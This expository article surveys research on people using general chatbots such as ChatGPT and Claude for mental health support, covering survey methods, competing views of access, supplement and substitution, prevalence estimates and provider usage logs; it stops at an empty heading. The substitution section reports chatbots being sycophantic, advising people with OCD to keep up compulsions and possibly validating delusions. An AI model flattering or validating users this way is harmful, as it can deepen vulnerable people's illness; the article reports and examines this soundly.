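# Spontaneous use of general chatbots for mental health support: who uses them and why

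## What spontaneous use is and how it is studied

Many people talk about their mental health with ChatGPT, Gemini and similar chatbots, which their makers offer for any task and not as treatment. This use is spontaneous when a person starts it without referral by a clinician or service. In an ordinary case, a woman who can't sleep after a quarrel with her partner might open ChatGPT on her phone, type out what each of them said, ask whether she overreacted, and exchange messages for a quarter of an hour. When Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, asked users in Belgium what they did with chatbots, one gave this sample message: "I feel bad about X. Is that correct?"

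Without the chatbot, the woman might have phoned her sister for informal help, meaning support from family, friends and other people who are not professionals. Or she might have used formal services, meaning a therapist, psychiatrist, counsellor or family doctor. Substitution is when she uses the chatbot instead of making a call or appointment she would otherwise have made. If she still makes the call, the chatbot is a supplement, as it was for the Belgian respondent who valued "support between therapy sessions". She may also have had nobody to phone, in which case the chatbot replaced nothing. Telling her sister or therapist about the chat later is disclosure. To tell substitution from the other cases, a researcher has to know what she would have done without the chatbot, which nobody can observe directly.

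### Kinds of chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Claude, runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It uses these predictions to compose a new reply each time. Companies and clinics design and offer purpose-built chatbots, such as Wysa, Woebot and Ash, for mental health or well-being. Companion apps, such as Replika, offer a character to talk to as a friend or partner.

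Researchers disagree about how to classify companion apps. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, group Replika with Woebot as a product that its maker markets for mental health, while *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) groups it with ChatGPT as a general-purpose product. Survey questions can blur the distinction further. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) listed Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, alongside ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI as examples of chatbots. They did not ask which product respondents had used, so a "yes" could refer to any of them.

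Trials have mostly tested purpose-built chatbots, so they do not settle questions about ChatGPT. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* reports that most interventions in earlier reviews used retrieval-based programs, which select from prewritten replies. Good results for those programs carry over poorly to a chatbot that writes its own answers. Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot that generates its replies, is closer in technology, but its developers trained it on cognitive behavioural techniques and tested it as a four-week programme. A spontaneous user of ChatGPT follows no programme. They choose when to talk and what about, they may never return, and OpenAI can change the model between visits. *From promise to practice* criticises the frequent treatment of systems with such different purposes as interchangeable.

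Users may move between purpose-built tools and general-purpose chatbots. After Ash left the United Kingdom, *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* asked respondents where they had turned instead and included general-purpose chatbots as one of the options.

### From scripted programs to ChatGPT

Chatbots for mental health are older than ChatGPT. Early versions of Woebot and Wysa ran mainly on decision trees, in which fixed rules led the user from one prepared message to the next. They could guide someone through an exercise but had little to offer on the details of a particular quarrel. When OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, anyone with a browser could describe a problem in their own words and get an answer. Makers of purpose-built chatbots have since adopted language models too, so these chatbots still differ from general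 ones in purpose, but less clearly in technology.

Interest in this use was evident by 2023, when YR Media's *People Seek Mental Health Support From ChatGPT* reported a poll by the company Tebra. Tebra asked 1,000 Americans whether they would rather talk to a chatbot than to a licensed therapist, so the poll measured preference rather than use. *The Typing Cure* (Song, Pendse and colleagues, 2024), an early research paper on people's experiences, followed in January 2024. The first research surveys date from the same year. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues) lists a survey of 107 members of the public and 86 mental health professionals, which ran from February to April 2024, and a survey of 428 students in the north-eastern United States. Luo, Wang and colleagues surveyed 270 regular ChatGPT users in 29 countries in April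 2024 for *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (2025).

The number of studies then grew quickly. Bodner and colleagues found 13 usable sources in August 2025 and six more by April 2026. One of these sources, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), reports the first nationally representative survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, conducted in February and March 2025.

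### What counts as mental health support

Bodner and colleagues sorted the wide range of terms they found in surveys into three groups, which they called therapy, emotional support and wellness support. In the 2025 youth survey, McBain's team asked about "advice or help" when feeling sad, angry or nervous, in words a 12-year-old would understand. Ueda and colleagues told their adult respondents that mental health concerns ranged from personal difficulties to mental health conditions. *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice*, by Australian researchers, offered a list of 13 concerns, from stress at work and the search for meaning to eating disorders and self-harm.

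The woman with the quarrel would count as a user under Ueda's wording, but she would probably say no if asked whether she had used AI for therapy. Survey wording therefore affects estimates of how common the practice is, sometimes greatly, and two surveys that both report on "mental health support" may have measured different things.

### Five kinds of evidence

For a **probability sample**, researchers draw people at random from a known population. RAND, the research institute behind both youth surveys, recruits adults to its standing panel from random samples of US Postal Service addresses, and these adults can consent for minors in their household. For the later survey, McBain, Cantor and colleagues invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21, and 1,009 answered. The team then weighted the answers to match the population. Those aged 18 to 21 made up 32% of respondents but 40% of the weighted sample,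 so their answers counted for more. Random selection justifies projecting the survey's percentages to the whole country.

These surveys still have weaknesses. Four in ten of those invited did not complete the survey, and they may differ from those who did. The questionnaire was online and in English. Estimates for small subgroups are also imprecise. The earlier survey had only 147 respondents aged 18 to 21, so an estimate of 20% for that group has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points either way, before any allowance for weighting. With 1,009 respondents, the margin is about 2.5 points.

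An **opt-in panel** is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. Ueda and colleagues used one to reach 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49, with quotas for sex, age, race and ethnicity, but warned against treating the sample as nationally representative. Quotas balance a sample only on the chosen traits. People who take online surveys for money may spend more time with software than their neighbours do, and quotas for age or sex don't correct for that. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which advises against claiming that such panels are representative and calls a margin of sampling error for them misleading.

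Fraud and carelessness make matters worse. SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help* explains that anyone can join, including automated programs that open many accounts. Bogus respondents also lean towards positive answers, according to *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), a news report on the polling organisation's findings. The effect is large for an uncommon behaviour. If 10% of honest respondents use chatbots for mental health, and 5% of the panel is bogus and always answers yes, the survey will show 14.5%. Screening is not a sure remedy. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reports a test of three methods, in which matching respondents to voter files increased error because it removed valid cases. Ueda and colleagues looked for implausibly fast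 and uniform answers and found only one respondent who gave both, which is better evidence against careless respondents than against competent bots.

Dutwin (2025), in *It's Time to Be Honest*, argues that opt-in estimates are often close to national benchmarks but less stable for subgroups, including adults under 30. Dutwin runs a competing probability panel, but the point matters here because much of the interest is in young people. Opt-in panels are more useful for experiments and for comparisons within the sample, such as whether distressed respondents use chatbots more than others do. Ueda and colleagues, for instance, randomly assigned respondents to one of two imagined situations and compared their attitudes.

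Some researchers recruit **only people who already use chatbots for mental health**. This is an efficient way to learn which products people choose, what they discuss and what reasons they give. It cannot show how common the practice is, a limit that Bernaerts and colleagues acknowledge for their sample of 276 members of the public, recruited through LinkedIn, press articles and lectures. High ratings from such samples also partly reflect who was eligible. Luo and colleagues, for example, studied regular users, which excluded anyone who tried ChatGPT once, found it useless and stopped.

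Clinic samples raise a related problem, because the share of chatbot users in them describes only people who have already come to a clinic. For example, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, studied patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital.

**Usage logs.** A usage log is a provider's record of real conversations, which researchers usually sort by topic with software. Anthropic's staff searched 4.5 million conversations with Claude for ones they classed as "affective", which included coaching and companionship as well as counselling. Logs do not depend on users' memory or willingness to disclose, but they usually count conversations rather than people. If 100 users each hold 50 conversations in a month, and 20 of them ask once about a panic attack, a fifth of the users have sought support but only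 0.4% of the conversations (20 of 5,000) are on that topic. A log also covers only one company's product, and it does not normally show whether the person has a therapist or what happened after the chat ended.

**Interviews and diaries.** For *A Conditional Companion* (2026), researchers interviewed 20 people in the United Kingdom who reported a diagnosis and already used chatbots for support. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) combined 18 interviews with a four-week diary in which eight people noted the reason for each exchange soon after it took place. Such studies can trace a sequence that a tick-box question misses, such as a bad night that leads to a chat and then a decision not to bother a friend. A diary also relies less on memory than an interview months later. Neither method reliably shows how common a reason is among users. If 12 of 20 interviewees mention cost, we learn that cost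 matters to some users but little about how many.

### Symptom scales

A clinical interview is too long for a survey, so researchers measure respondents' distress with a short questionnaire. The most common one in this literature is the Patient Health Questionnaire-4 (PHQ-4), which Kroenke, Spitzer, Williams and Löwe published in 2009. Respondents rate how often in the past two weeks they have been bothered by each of four problems: little interest or pleasure in doing things, feeling down or hopeless, feeling nervous or on edge, and being unable to stop worrying. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, for a total between 0 and 12. The usual cutoff is 6, which a person reaches, for example, by having three of the four problems on more than half the days.

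*Psychometric properties and age- and gender-specific normative values* (Dimitrov, Brähler and colleagues, 2026) describes the scale as a screen that should be followed by a fuller assessment, so a score of 6 is not a diagnosis. That assessment is needed because the screen also flags people who don't have the disorder. According to *Cross-Sectional Analysis of Mental Health among University Students*, the two depression questions, with a cutoff of 3, correctly identify 83% of people with major depression and correctly rule out 92% of those without it. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have major depression, the questions would flag 83 of those 100 and 72 of the other 900, so nearly half of the people flagged would not have it.

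The scale can also be used to check who is in a sample. Burus and Weber (2026), in *Trends in psychological distress among US adults*, found that 14.9% of American adults, and 24.7% of those aged 18 to 34, scored 6 or more in a nationally representative survey in 2024. In Ueda's opt-in panel, 34.4% did. The comparison is rough because the surveys were a year apart and the national one had a response rate of only 27%. Still, people in the panel seem more distressed than the general population of the same age, perhaps because the invitation described a survey about seeking help for mental health.

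### Reading an adjusted odds ratio

Researchers often report differences between groups as odds ratios, which readers easily mistake for ratios of probabilities, so they overestimate the difference. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 13% of one group use chatbots for mental health, their odds are 0.13 ÷ 0.87, or about 0.149. If the odds ratio for a second group is 2.1, that group's odds are 0.149 × 2.1, or about 0.314. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so about 24% of the second group are users (0.314 ÷ 1.314). Multiplying 13% by 2.1 would give 27%, which is too high.

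The gap widens as the behaviour becomes more common. From a base of 1%, the same ratio gives 2.1%, and the shortcut gives about the same figure. From a base of 50%, the ratio gives 68%, but the shortcut gives an impossible 105%. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives a published example from an arthritis trial in which 59% of patients responded to the drug and 26% to placebo. The odds ratio was 4.0, but patients on the drug were only 2.2 times as likely to respond.

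An "adjusted" ratio takes into account other differences that the researchers measured. When Ueda and colleagues compared distressed respondents with the rest, they adjusted for gender, age, race, income, education, employment and several other traits. They could not adjust for things they did not ask about, such as time on a waiting list for therapy. An adjusted ratio also does not show whether distress leads people to chatbots or heavy use adds to distress. Most reports give a 95% confidence interval beside the ratio, which is a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If that range includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the groups.

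## Four views of what this use means for mental health care

Clinicians and researchers who write about this practice mostly hold one or more of four views. On the access view, chatbots reach people whom services miss. On the supplement view, most users already know professional care and use a chatbot alongside it. On the substitution view, chatbots replace or delay human help and lack what makes that help work. On the measurement view, nobody yet knows how common the practice is or what it means, because studies measure different things.

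### The access view

In an interview with Powell (2026), *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, Hao Yu argued that chatbots could help people who lack access to care. Yu is an associate professor of population medicine at Harvard Medical School and worked on both RAND youth surveys. The United States has an acute shortage of psychiatrists, especially for children, and only half of the people with mental health needs receive treatment. A chatbot needs no appointment, is available at any hour and rarely responds harshly or impatiently. Yu thinks these advantages matter most in rural and remote areas, where clinicians are scarcest. Without ChatGPT, a teenager there may get no help at all, so even modest help would be a gain. Yu adds that the advice has to be sound, and that there is little evidence on whether companies have installed the guardrails they promised.

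Researchers at Sentio, a Californian non-profit that trains marriage and family therapists, add cost and timing to the argument. Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support*, surveyed 499 American adults who had an ongoing mental health condition and had used a language model. Of these, 49% had used one for mental health support. Among that group, 90% gave accessibility as a main reason and 70% gave affordability. One respondent turned to a chatbot after a death in the family because they "couldn't reach anybody else in the middle of the night". That person may well have had friends, and even a therapist, but people can be without support for a few hours as well as for years.

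The Royal College of Psychiatrists reported in *Half a million children on mental health waiting lists in England* (2026) that 550,610 children and young people in England were waiting for treatment after a referral at the end of November 2025. Of these, 53% had been waiting for over a year and 30% for over two years. These families have already asked for professional care, so a lack of interest can't explain why they go without it. The college fears that they will turn to chatbots but gives no figure for how many have.

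The access view depends on the premise that, without the chatbot, the user would have had no human help, or none in time. A shortage of clinicians makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because someone who lives far from any psychiatrist may not want to see one anyway. If people turned to chatbots just as readily where human help was free and quick to reach, that would be evidence against the view.

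Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who led *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, says in the Maxwell School's *AI is changing how people seek mental health support* that many young adults seem more comfortable with AI than with the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, even though the US lifeline is free, open 24 hours a day and takes texts and chats as well as calls. This suggests that some users are avoiding other people rather than a fee or a wait, although the comparison is imperfect because someone upset about a quarrel may not think a crisis line is meant for them. British users gave both kinds of reason in Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. Long waiting times mattered to 24% of them, and the same share were uncomfortable discussing their mental health with friends or family.

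### The supplement view

People who ask a chatbot about their mental health have already noticed a problem and decided to act on it, and many had previously sought professional help. Patients who see a therapist for an hour a week may want to rehearse a difficult conversation or go over a breathing exercise between sessions. A chatbot can help with that without reducing the therapist's role, so the patient gets more help overall.

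The Sentio survey supports this view as well as the access view. Of the respondents who used language models for support, 87% also had experience of human therapy, and Rousmaniere and colleagues conclude that chatbots may be "complementing" therapists rather than replacing them. They suggest that a chatbot could keep patients engaged between visits, or act as a "gateway" that leads new people to a therapist. They also compare chatbots to cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. One weakness in the comparison is that the banks owned the machines and employed the tellers, so savings on one could pay for the other, whereas the money people save by using ChatGPT doesn't pay for a clinic.

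Some psychologists also report that their patients use AI alongside therapy. The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists in April 2026 for *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. More than three-quarters said patients talked about AI in therapy. Some had patients who used it to assist with their treatment (33%) or as an additional mental health professional (35%), and the association concluded that many patients "appear to be supplementing" their care. The Washington Times (2026) drew a similar conclusion from RAND's later youth survey, because use was widespread among young people already in formal care.

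None of this rules out substitution. Only 6.3% of the invited psychologists completed the survey, and its percentages are shares of psychologists, so one patient in a full caseload is enough for a psychologist to answer yes. Patients who gave up therapy for ChatGPT would no longer be seeing a psychologist who could report it. The Sentio survey admitted only people with an ongoing condition, and its 87% includes anyone who had ever had therapy, even someone who saw a therapist for two months in 2015 and never went back.

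The supplement view depends on the premise that people get as much human help after they start using a chatbot as they did before. A fall in their appointments or calls to friends would count against it. Ueda reports a possible sign of such a fall from the opt-in survey of 1,805 adults. Among respondents who had ever seen a professional, 28.4% said they had gone less often since they began using AI for the same purpose.

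### The substitution view

In November 2025 the American Psychological Association advised people not to rely on chatbots for psychotherapy or psychological treatment. The *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) accepts much of the access view, including the shortage of providers and the difficulties of people without adequate insurance, but objects to the kind of support chatbots give. The therapeutic alliance, a strong, trusting relationship between patient and clinician, is one of the most reliable predictors of successful treatment. A user may feel such a bond with a chatbot, but the relationship is one-sided. Many chatbots are also sycophantic, tending to agree with whatever the user says, while clinicians learn when to support a patient and when to challenge one. A text-based chatbot also cannot pick up the tone of voice and facial expressions that clinicians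 use to judge how someone is.

Vaile Wright, who works on health care innovation at the association, told a panel in January 2026 that unconditional validation "feels very good" but "is not therapy", according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. In *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI*, published by the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), the British therapist Amanda MacDonald gives the example of chatbots that have advised people with obsessive-compulsive disorder to continue their compulsions. A person who fears contamination feels better after washing their hands again, but the relief strengthens the habit, and a therapist would help them resist the compulsion.

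The second half of the argument is that someone who feels better after half an hour with ChatGPT has less reason to phone a friend or book an appointment, so an illness that a clinician could treat may last longer. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher, has asked whether people lose opportunities for human help in this way. The National Counselling & Psychotherapy Society, another British body, raises a longer-term concern in its *Briefing Note AI and Mental Health*. Talking to a friend or counsellor requires people to express their needs and tolerate disagreement or imperfect understanding, and they get better at this with practice. A chatbot can soothe them for the moment without making them any more able to cope.

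Professional bodies have drawn different policies from these arguments. The American Psychological Association accepts that a chatbot may be a "supportive adjunct, not substitute" to ongoing therapy. The president of the British Psychological Society took a similar position in BPS (2025), as did BACP in *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026), its response to a national commission on the regulation of AI in health care. BACP wants technology to "strengthen and complement human care and not replace it". RCPsych is more worried, at least about children, and warns that long waits could lead to "a dangerous reliance on AI chatbots". It asks for nationwide guidance that families can get quickly and for free. Three Irish bodies that together represent 14,300 professionals went furthest, calling for legislation in IACP's *Healthcare bodies demand immediate ban on AI ‘therapy’*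 (2026).

When these bodies call chatbots a complement, they are advising people on how to use them, and people may not use them that way. Following this advice also requires clinicians who can discuss a patient's chatbot use competently, and many doubt that the profession is ready. The American Psychiatric Association, a separate organisation with the same initials, surveyed more than 2,000 psychiatrists in early 2026. In its *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice*, 80% were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI.

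Allen Frances, the Duke University psychiatrist who led the task force for the fourth edition of the American manual of mental disorders, also expects chatbots to replace therapists, but for nearly the opposite reason. Frances (2025), in *Warning*, describes them as "credible, often excellent, therapists" that cost little and are always available. Frances argues that most people with everyday problems or milder disorders will find them useful and gradually prefer them. Chatbots could harm a minority with conditions such as psychosis, bipolar disorder or eating disorders, because a program built to validate its user may also validate a delusion. Frances also expects some users to become addicted and to seek less human contact. Frances therefore recommends that therapists retrain for severe and complex cases, and for work that chatbots do badly, such as family therapy and emergencies. Frances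 says these opinions rest "mostly on intuition and experience, not facts".

The professional bodies and Frances agree that chatbots could realistically replace professional care, but disagree about how much most people would lose. Both also have something at stake, since chatbots may take work from the bodies' members, and Frances writes openly as a therapist looking for ways the profession can survive.

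BACP cites its own polling as evidence that substitution is already happening. In *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health*, 46% of respondents aged 16 to 24 said they had used AI instead of speaking to a real person about their mental health. For 31% the person was a friend, and for 20% a therapist. The wording "instead of" makes this a closer measure of substitution than most survey questions. But a yes may refer to a single occasion, and it relies on the respondent's guess about what they would otherwise have done. Even someone who never had a therapist could reasonably say they used AI instead of one.

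Unlike the access view, this view assumes that the user would otherwise have turned to a person, and sooner. Evidence that people see professionals at least as often after taking up chatbots as before would count against that assumption. The claim that chatbots lack what makes care work needs a different test. If users of general-purpose chatbots recovered as well as similar people in therapy, the missing therapeutic alliance would matter less than the professional bodies suppose. The alliance may also matter little to someone who only wants help wording an apology.

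### The measurement view

In their review, Bodner, John Torous (a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston) and colleagues hold that an exact estimate of use is impossible for now, partly because surveys define mental health support differently or not at all. They mention estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users, but the 3%, from Anthropic's study of Claude, is a share of conversations, not of people. For the 70%, they cite a survey of American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, but their own table gives only 12% for emotional or mental health support in that survey.

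Most of the studies used online samples without verifying that the respondents were human. There is little data on older adults or on people with a diagnosed mental illness, for whom the dispute over access and substitution matters a great deal. Chatbots also change so quickly that people surveyed a year ago were using a different product. Harm is even harder to count, and Torous told the National Academy of Medicine panel that researchers have neither a list of the harms that chatbots cause nor methods for measuring them. Many researchers study deaths by suicide, which leaves less severe harms largely unexamined.

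Bodner and colleagues warn that a similar problem has already hurt the credibility of research on mental health apps, where researchers didn't agree on what counted as "engagement." They propose a set of shared definitions, starting with the distinction between wellness and mental health support.

People can hold this view without thinking the practice is rare. The review's rough estimate, which comes with many caveats, is that 27% of AI users do this, and Torous told the panel that one in three people have used a chatbot for emotional support, broadly defined. Laura Erickson-Schroth of The Jed Foundation, which works on young people's mental health, thought surveys may miss some users because many young people ask about things that affect their mental health without thinking of these as mental health questions.

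The premise is that differences in method are large enough to obscure whatever the studies have in common. Consistent results from random samples asked similar questions would weaken it. Some conclusions can also hold even when "support" is vaguely defined. RAND found a rise from 13.1% to 19.2% between two similar youth surveys a year apart, which is evidence of growth even if both levels depend on the wording. Researchers also don't need to define "support" to count how many appointments patients cancel after they start using a chatbot.

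### What the American public thinks

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked a probability sample of 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to hurt or to help people who use them for support with each of three problems. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report the answers in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*.

| Answer | Loneliness | Depression | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
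| Chatbots hurt more | 39% | 36% | 29% |
| Chatbots help more | 19% | 17% | 22% |
| Neither | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| Not sure | 27% | 33% | 31% |

For loneliness and depression, those who see more harm outnumber those who see more help by about two to one. No answer has a majority, though, and for stress the most common answer is "not sure". Overall, 47% of Americans chose either "neither" or "not sure" for depression, and 49% did for stress. Uncertainty rises with age. Among people aged 65 and over, 46% were unsure about depression, compared with 20% of those under 30.

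Adults under 30 are more likely than older people to use chatbots for emotional support, but also the most likely to think that chatbots do harm. About half of them (49%) said that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% said that they do more to help. For stress, they were almost evenly split, with 32% saying that chatbots do more to hurt and 30% that they do more to help. The young adults who use chatbots for support may not be the ones who think they do harm, or users may worry more about others than about themselves. The published results don't separate users from non-users, so they don't show which explanation is right.

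Asian adults were the exception to the general pessimism. On loneliness, 37% of them saw more help than harm and 25% saw more harm than help, compared with 16% and 43% of white adults. The results for Asian adults represent English speakers only. Differences by gender, education and income were small or absent.

The survey found considerable public support for the professional bodies' caution, though a large part of the public is undecided. It measured opinions about other people's use of chatbots, so it can't show whether chatbots help or hurt.

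### Where the views agree and where they part

Much of the disagreement would disappear if each side specified which users it meant. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* reports a September 2025 poll of Americans who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. Asked whom they would talk to if they could no longer use a chatbot, 53% said they had a strong network of friends and family, 22% routinely saw a mental health professional, and 17% would have nobody. The access view fits the last group best, and the supplement view may fit many of those who see a professional. The substitution view could apply to anyone who has someone to turn to but now does so less, which the poll did not measure. The poll had only 353 respondents and a margin of error of 6.8 points, so it gives at best a rough idea of how users divide among these groups.

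The same person can move from one group to another. A teenager on an English waiting list might use ChatGPT because nobody else is available, keep using it between sessions once treatment starts, and later skip sessions because talking to the chatbot is easier. Severity matters too, as Frances argues, since a chatbot that helps many people with ordinary worries could endanger someone who is becoming psychotic. Many psychologists seem to hold several of these views at once. In the American Psychological Association survey, 93% had concerns about certain patients using chatbots, but 54% were comfortable with some patients using them, and 40% were optimistic that chatbots will be able to help when no professional is available.

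The main disagreement is over whether the gains outweigh the losses. Suppose that among 100 users, 17 get help where they would have had none and 20 cut back on human help. Counting users alone favours the substitution view. But the overall effect could still be good if the 17 were in serious distress and the 20 gave up only an occasional chat about work. If the 20 had stopped treatment for severe depression, it could be very bad.

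To strike that balance, researchers would have to answer five questions on which the views part:

- **How many people use chatbots this way?** Rousmaniere and colleagues think that ChatGPT may be the largest provider of support in the United States, while Bodner and colleagues doubt that a precise figure is possible yet.
- **Who are they?** The access view predicts many users without care, and the supplement view predicts many who have it.
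- **Why do they choose a chatbot?** If cost and waiting lists are the reason, more clinicians would bring people back to human care. If users would rather not face a person, more clinicians might change little.
- **What effect does it have?** Users often feel validated, and the professional bodies deny that this is the same as getting better.
- **Do users go on to human help?** A chatbot could be a first step towards a therapist, or it could give just enough relief that the person never makes the call.

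## How many people use chatbots this way

Nationally representative surveys suggest that between one in six and one in four American adults have used a chatbot for their mental health. KFF, a health policy research organisation, puts the share at 16%, while a survey by Stade and colleagues, cited by Bernaerts and colleagues, found 24%. Published figures range more widely, from 3% to 70%, and people who quote them often treat them as competing estimates of the same thing.

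The 3% is a share of conversations and the 70% refers to companionship, so neither is the share of people who have sought mental health support. In Common Sense Media's survey, 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions, according to epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026). About one in three in the same survey used them for social interaction and relationships, as Gizmodo reported, compared with the 12% who used them for emotional or mental health support.

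### Why surveys disagree

Two polls of American adults differ by almost 39 percentage points on how many use AI for mental health support. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a December 2025 poll of 507 adults for George Mason University, in which 53.6% said they used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. BetterHelp, an online therapy company, surveyed 2,000 adults in March 2026. Its *Why People Are Using AI for Mental Health* reports that 15% currently used AI for mental health support, up six percentage points from a year earlier.

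Chance can't explain a gap that wide, since the margin of error for 507 randomly chosen people is between four and five points. The wording probably explains part of it. Someone who asks Gemini to plan a busy week because deadlines make them anxious is managing stress, but may not call that mental health support. Wording may not explain all of it, though, because about 15% of the George Mason respondents said they did this every day, the same share that BetterHelp found doing it at all. The George Mason sample may have over-represented keen users of AI. Its most striking figure, 80% among people aged 25 to 34, probably comes from fewer than 100 respondents.

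Estimates of how many people use chatbots for their mental health depend as much on the period counted as on the wording of the question. Of the 181 Belgian psychology students who agreed to take part in the study by Bernaerts and colleagues, 73 (40%) had used a chatbot for this purpose at some point, 23 (13%) did so at least monthly, and 7 (4%) did so weekly. None did so daily.

The same problem affects comparisons between British figures. Mental Health UK reported that over one in three people had used chatbots for support, while *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes in a given week. Both could be right, since only the second figure is limited to a single week. Ueda's 35% is harder to reconcile with the 8%, because it also counts use at least once a week,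 but it comes from an opt-in panel of unusually distressed Americans under 50.

Between RAND's two youth surveys, the share of young people who had used a chatbot for mental health advice rose from about 13% to about 19%. Two-thirds of the users in the first survey did so at least monthly, according to Brown University School of Public Health (2025), compared with a little over 40% in the second, according to ICT&Health's *One in five teens use AI for mental health support*. Multiplying these shares puts monthly users at about 9% of all young people in the first survey and about 8% in the second, so most of the growth seems to come from occasional users.

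Some pollsters report the percentage of all adults who have used a chatbot for mental health support, while others report the percentage among adults who use AI. If 60% of adults use chatbots and 27% of those users have turned to one for mental health support, a pollster could report the same result as 27% of users or about 16% of all adults.

### The estimate of 27%

The central estimate in a 2026 review by Bodner and colleagues in *npj Digital Public Health* is that around 27% of AI users have used it for some form of mental health support. They included 19 sources from searches in August 2025 and April 2026. They define support broadly, to include companionship, well-being guidance, emotional support and conversations that resemble therapy.

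The average of these surveys is hard to interpret because they measured different things. Suppose one pollster asks every adult in a town whether they used a chatbot for mental health support in the past month and gets 10%, while another asks only the town's AI users whether they have ever done so and gets 40%. The average, 25%, doesn't estimate the share for any particular group or period, even if both polls are accurate. A more careful analyst would first convert both results to the same population and period, but pollsters seldom publish enough detail for that.

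Results also differ by whether a poll verified its respondents' identities. Bodner and colleagues found an average of 19% in polls that did and about 36% in polls that did not. Bogus respondents, who tend to give positive answers, are an obvious possible explanation, but they would have to be very numerous to produce the whole gap. If the true figure is 19% and every bogus respondent says yes, about 21% of respondents in the unverified polls would have to be bogus. If only 5% were bogus, the result would be about 23%.

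Other differences between the polls must therefore explain some of the gap, unless fraud is far worse than that. Pollsters who verify identities may also ask narrower questions or recruit people who spend less time online. The review has only 19 sources, so a few unusual polls could shift either average a lot.

The 27% is about midway between the two averages, so it depends on how many polls of each kind the reviewers happened to find. The same two averages would have combined to about 23% if three-quarters of the polls had verified identities, and to about 32% if only a quarter had, even with no difference in people's behaviour.

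The lower average deserves more weight because the best-understood error in unverified polls raises the figure. It is also close to what KFF and RAND found with random samples, though that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because RAND's first youth survey is one of the 19 sources. Roughly a fifth of AI users is a more defensible estimate than a quarter or a third, but a difference of a few points doesn't mean much.

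### What the usage logs count

Usage logs give much lower figures than surveys. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort users' messages from May 2024 to July 2025 into 24 topics. Relationships and personal reflection, the topic closest to mental health, accounted for 1.9% of messages. That could be too low as a measure of mental health support, because each message could go into only one topic, and a question about how to stop a panic attack might have gone into health and self-care instead.

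The 1.9% figure can't support the conclusion of a United Nations University article that AI becoming people's therapist and companion is a myth. It amounts to nearly 50 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day, and it doesn't show how many people sent them. Gizmodo mistakenly gave the share for relationships and personal reflection as 0.4%, which is the figure for games and role-play.

Anthropic's figure for Claude is similar but covers a different set of conversations. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of conversations as affective, meaning personal exchanges that people began out of an emotional or psychological need. The category is broader than mental health in some ways, since it includes career coaching, relationship advice, and some counselling conversations in which professionals drafted clinical documents. It is narrower in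 other ways. According to the *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), it excludes requests for medical information, so a conversation only about the side effects of an antidepressant would not count.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of conversations in March and April 2026 sought personal guidance, twice the figure in the 2025 study. The two studies counted different things, so the higher figure does not show that emotional use doubled. The 2026 study counted conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, including whether to take a job or how to pay off a credit card. It would not have counted someone who wanted to vent and asked for no advice, though the 2025 study could have.

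Less than half of the 6% is likely to concern mental health. Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations, relationships 12% and personal development 6%, which together come to about 2.7% of all the conversations studied. The share about mental health is probably lower still, because health and wellness includes questions such as what dose of a medicine to take.

For the 2026 study, Anthropic filtered a million conversations for unique users, leaving about 639,000, which kept heavy users from distorting the result by being counted many times. But 6% is still not the share of users who seek guidance. A user who asked about a divorce on Monday and a spreadsheet on Tuesday would count only if the sample included Monday's conversation.

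#### Newer logs

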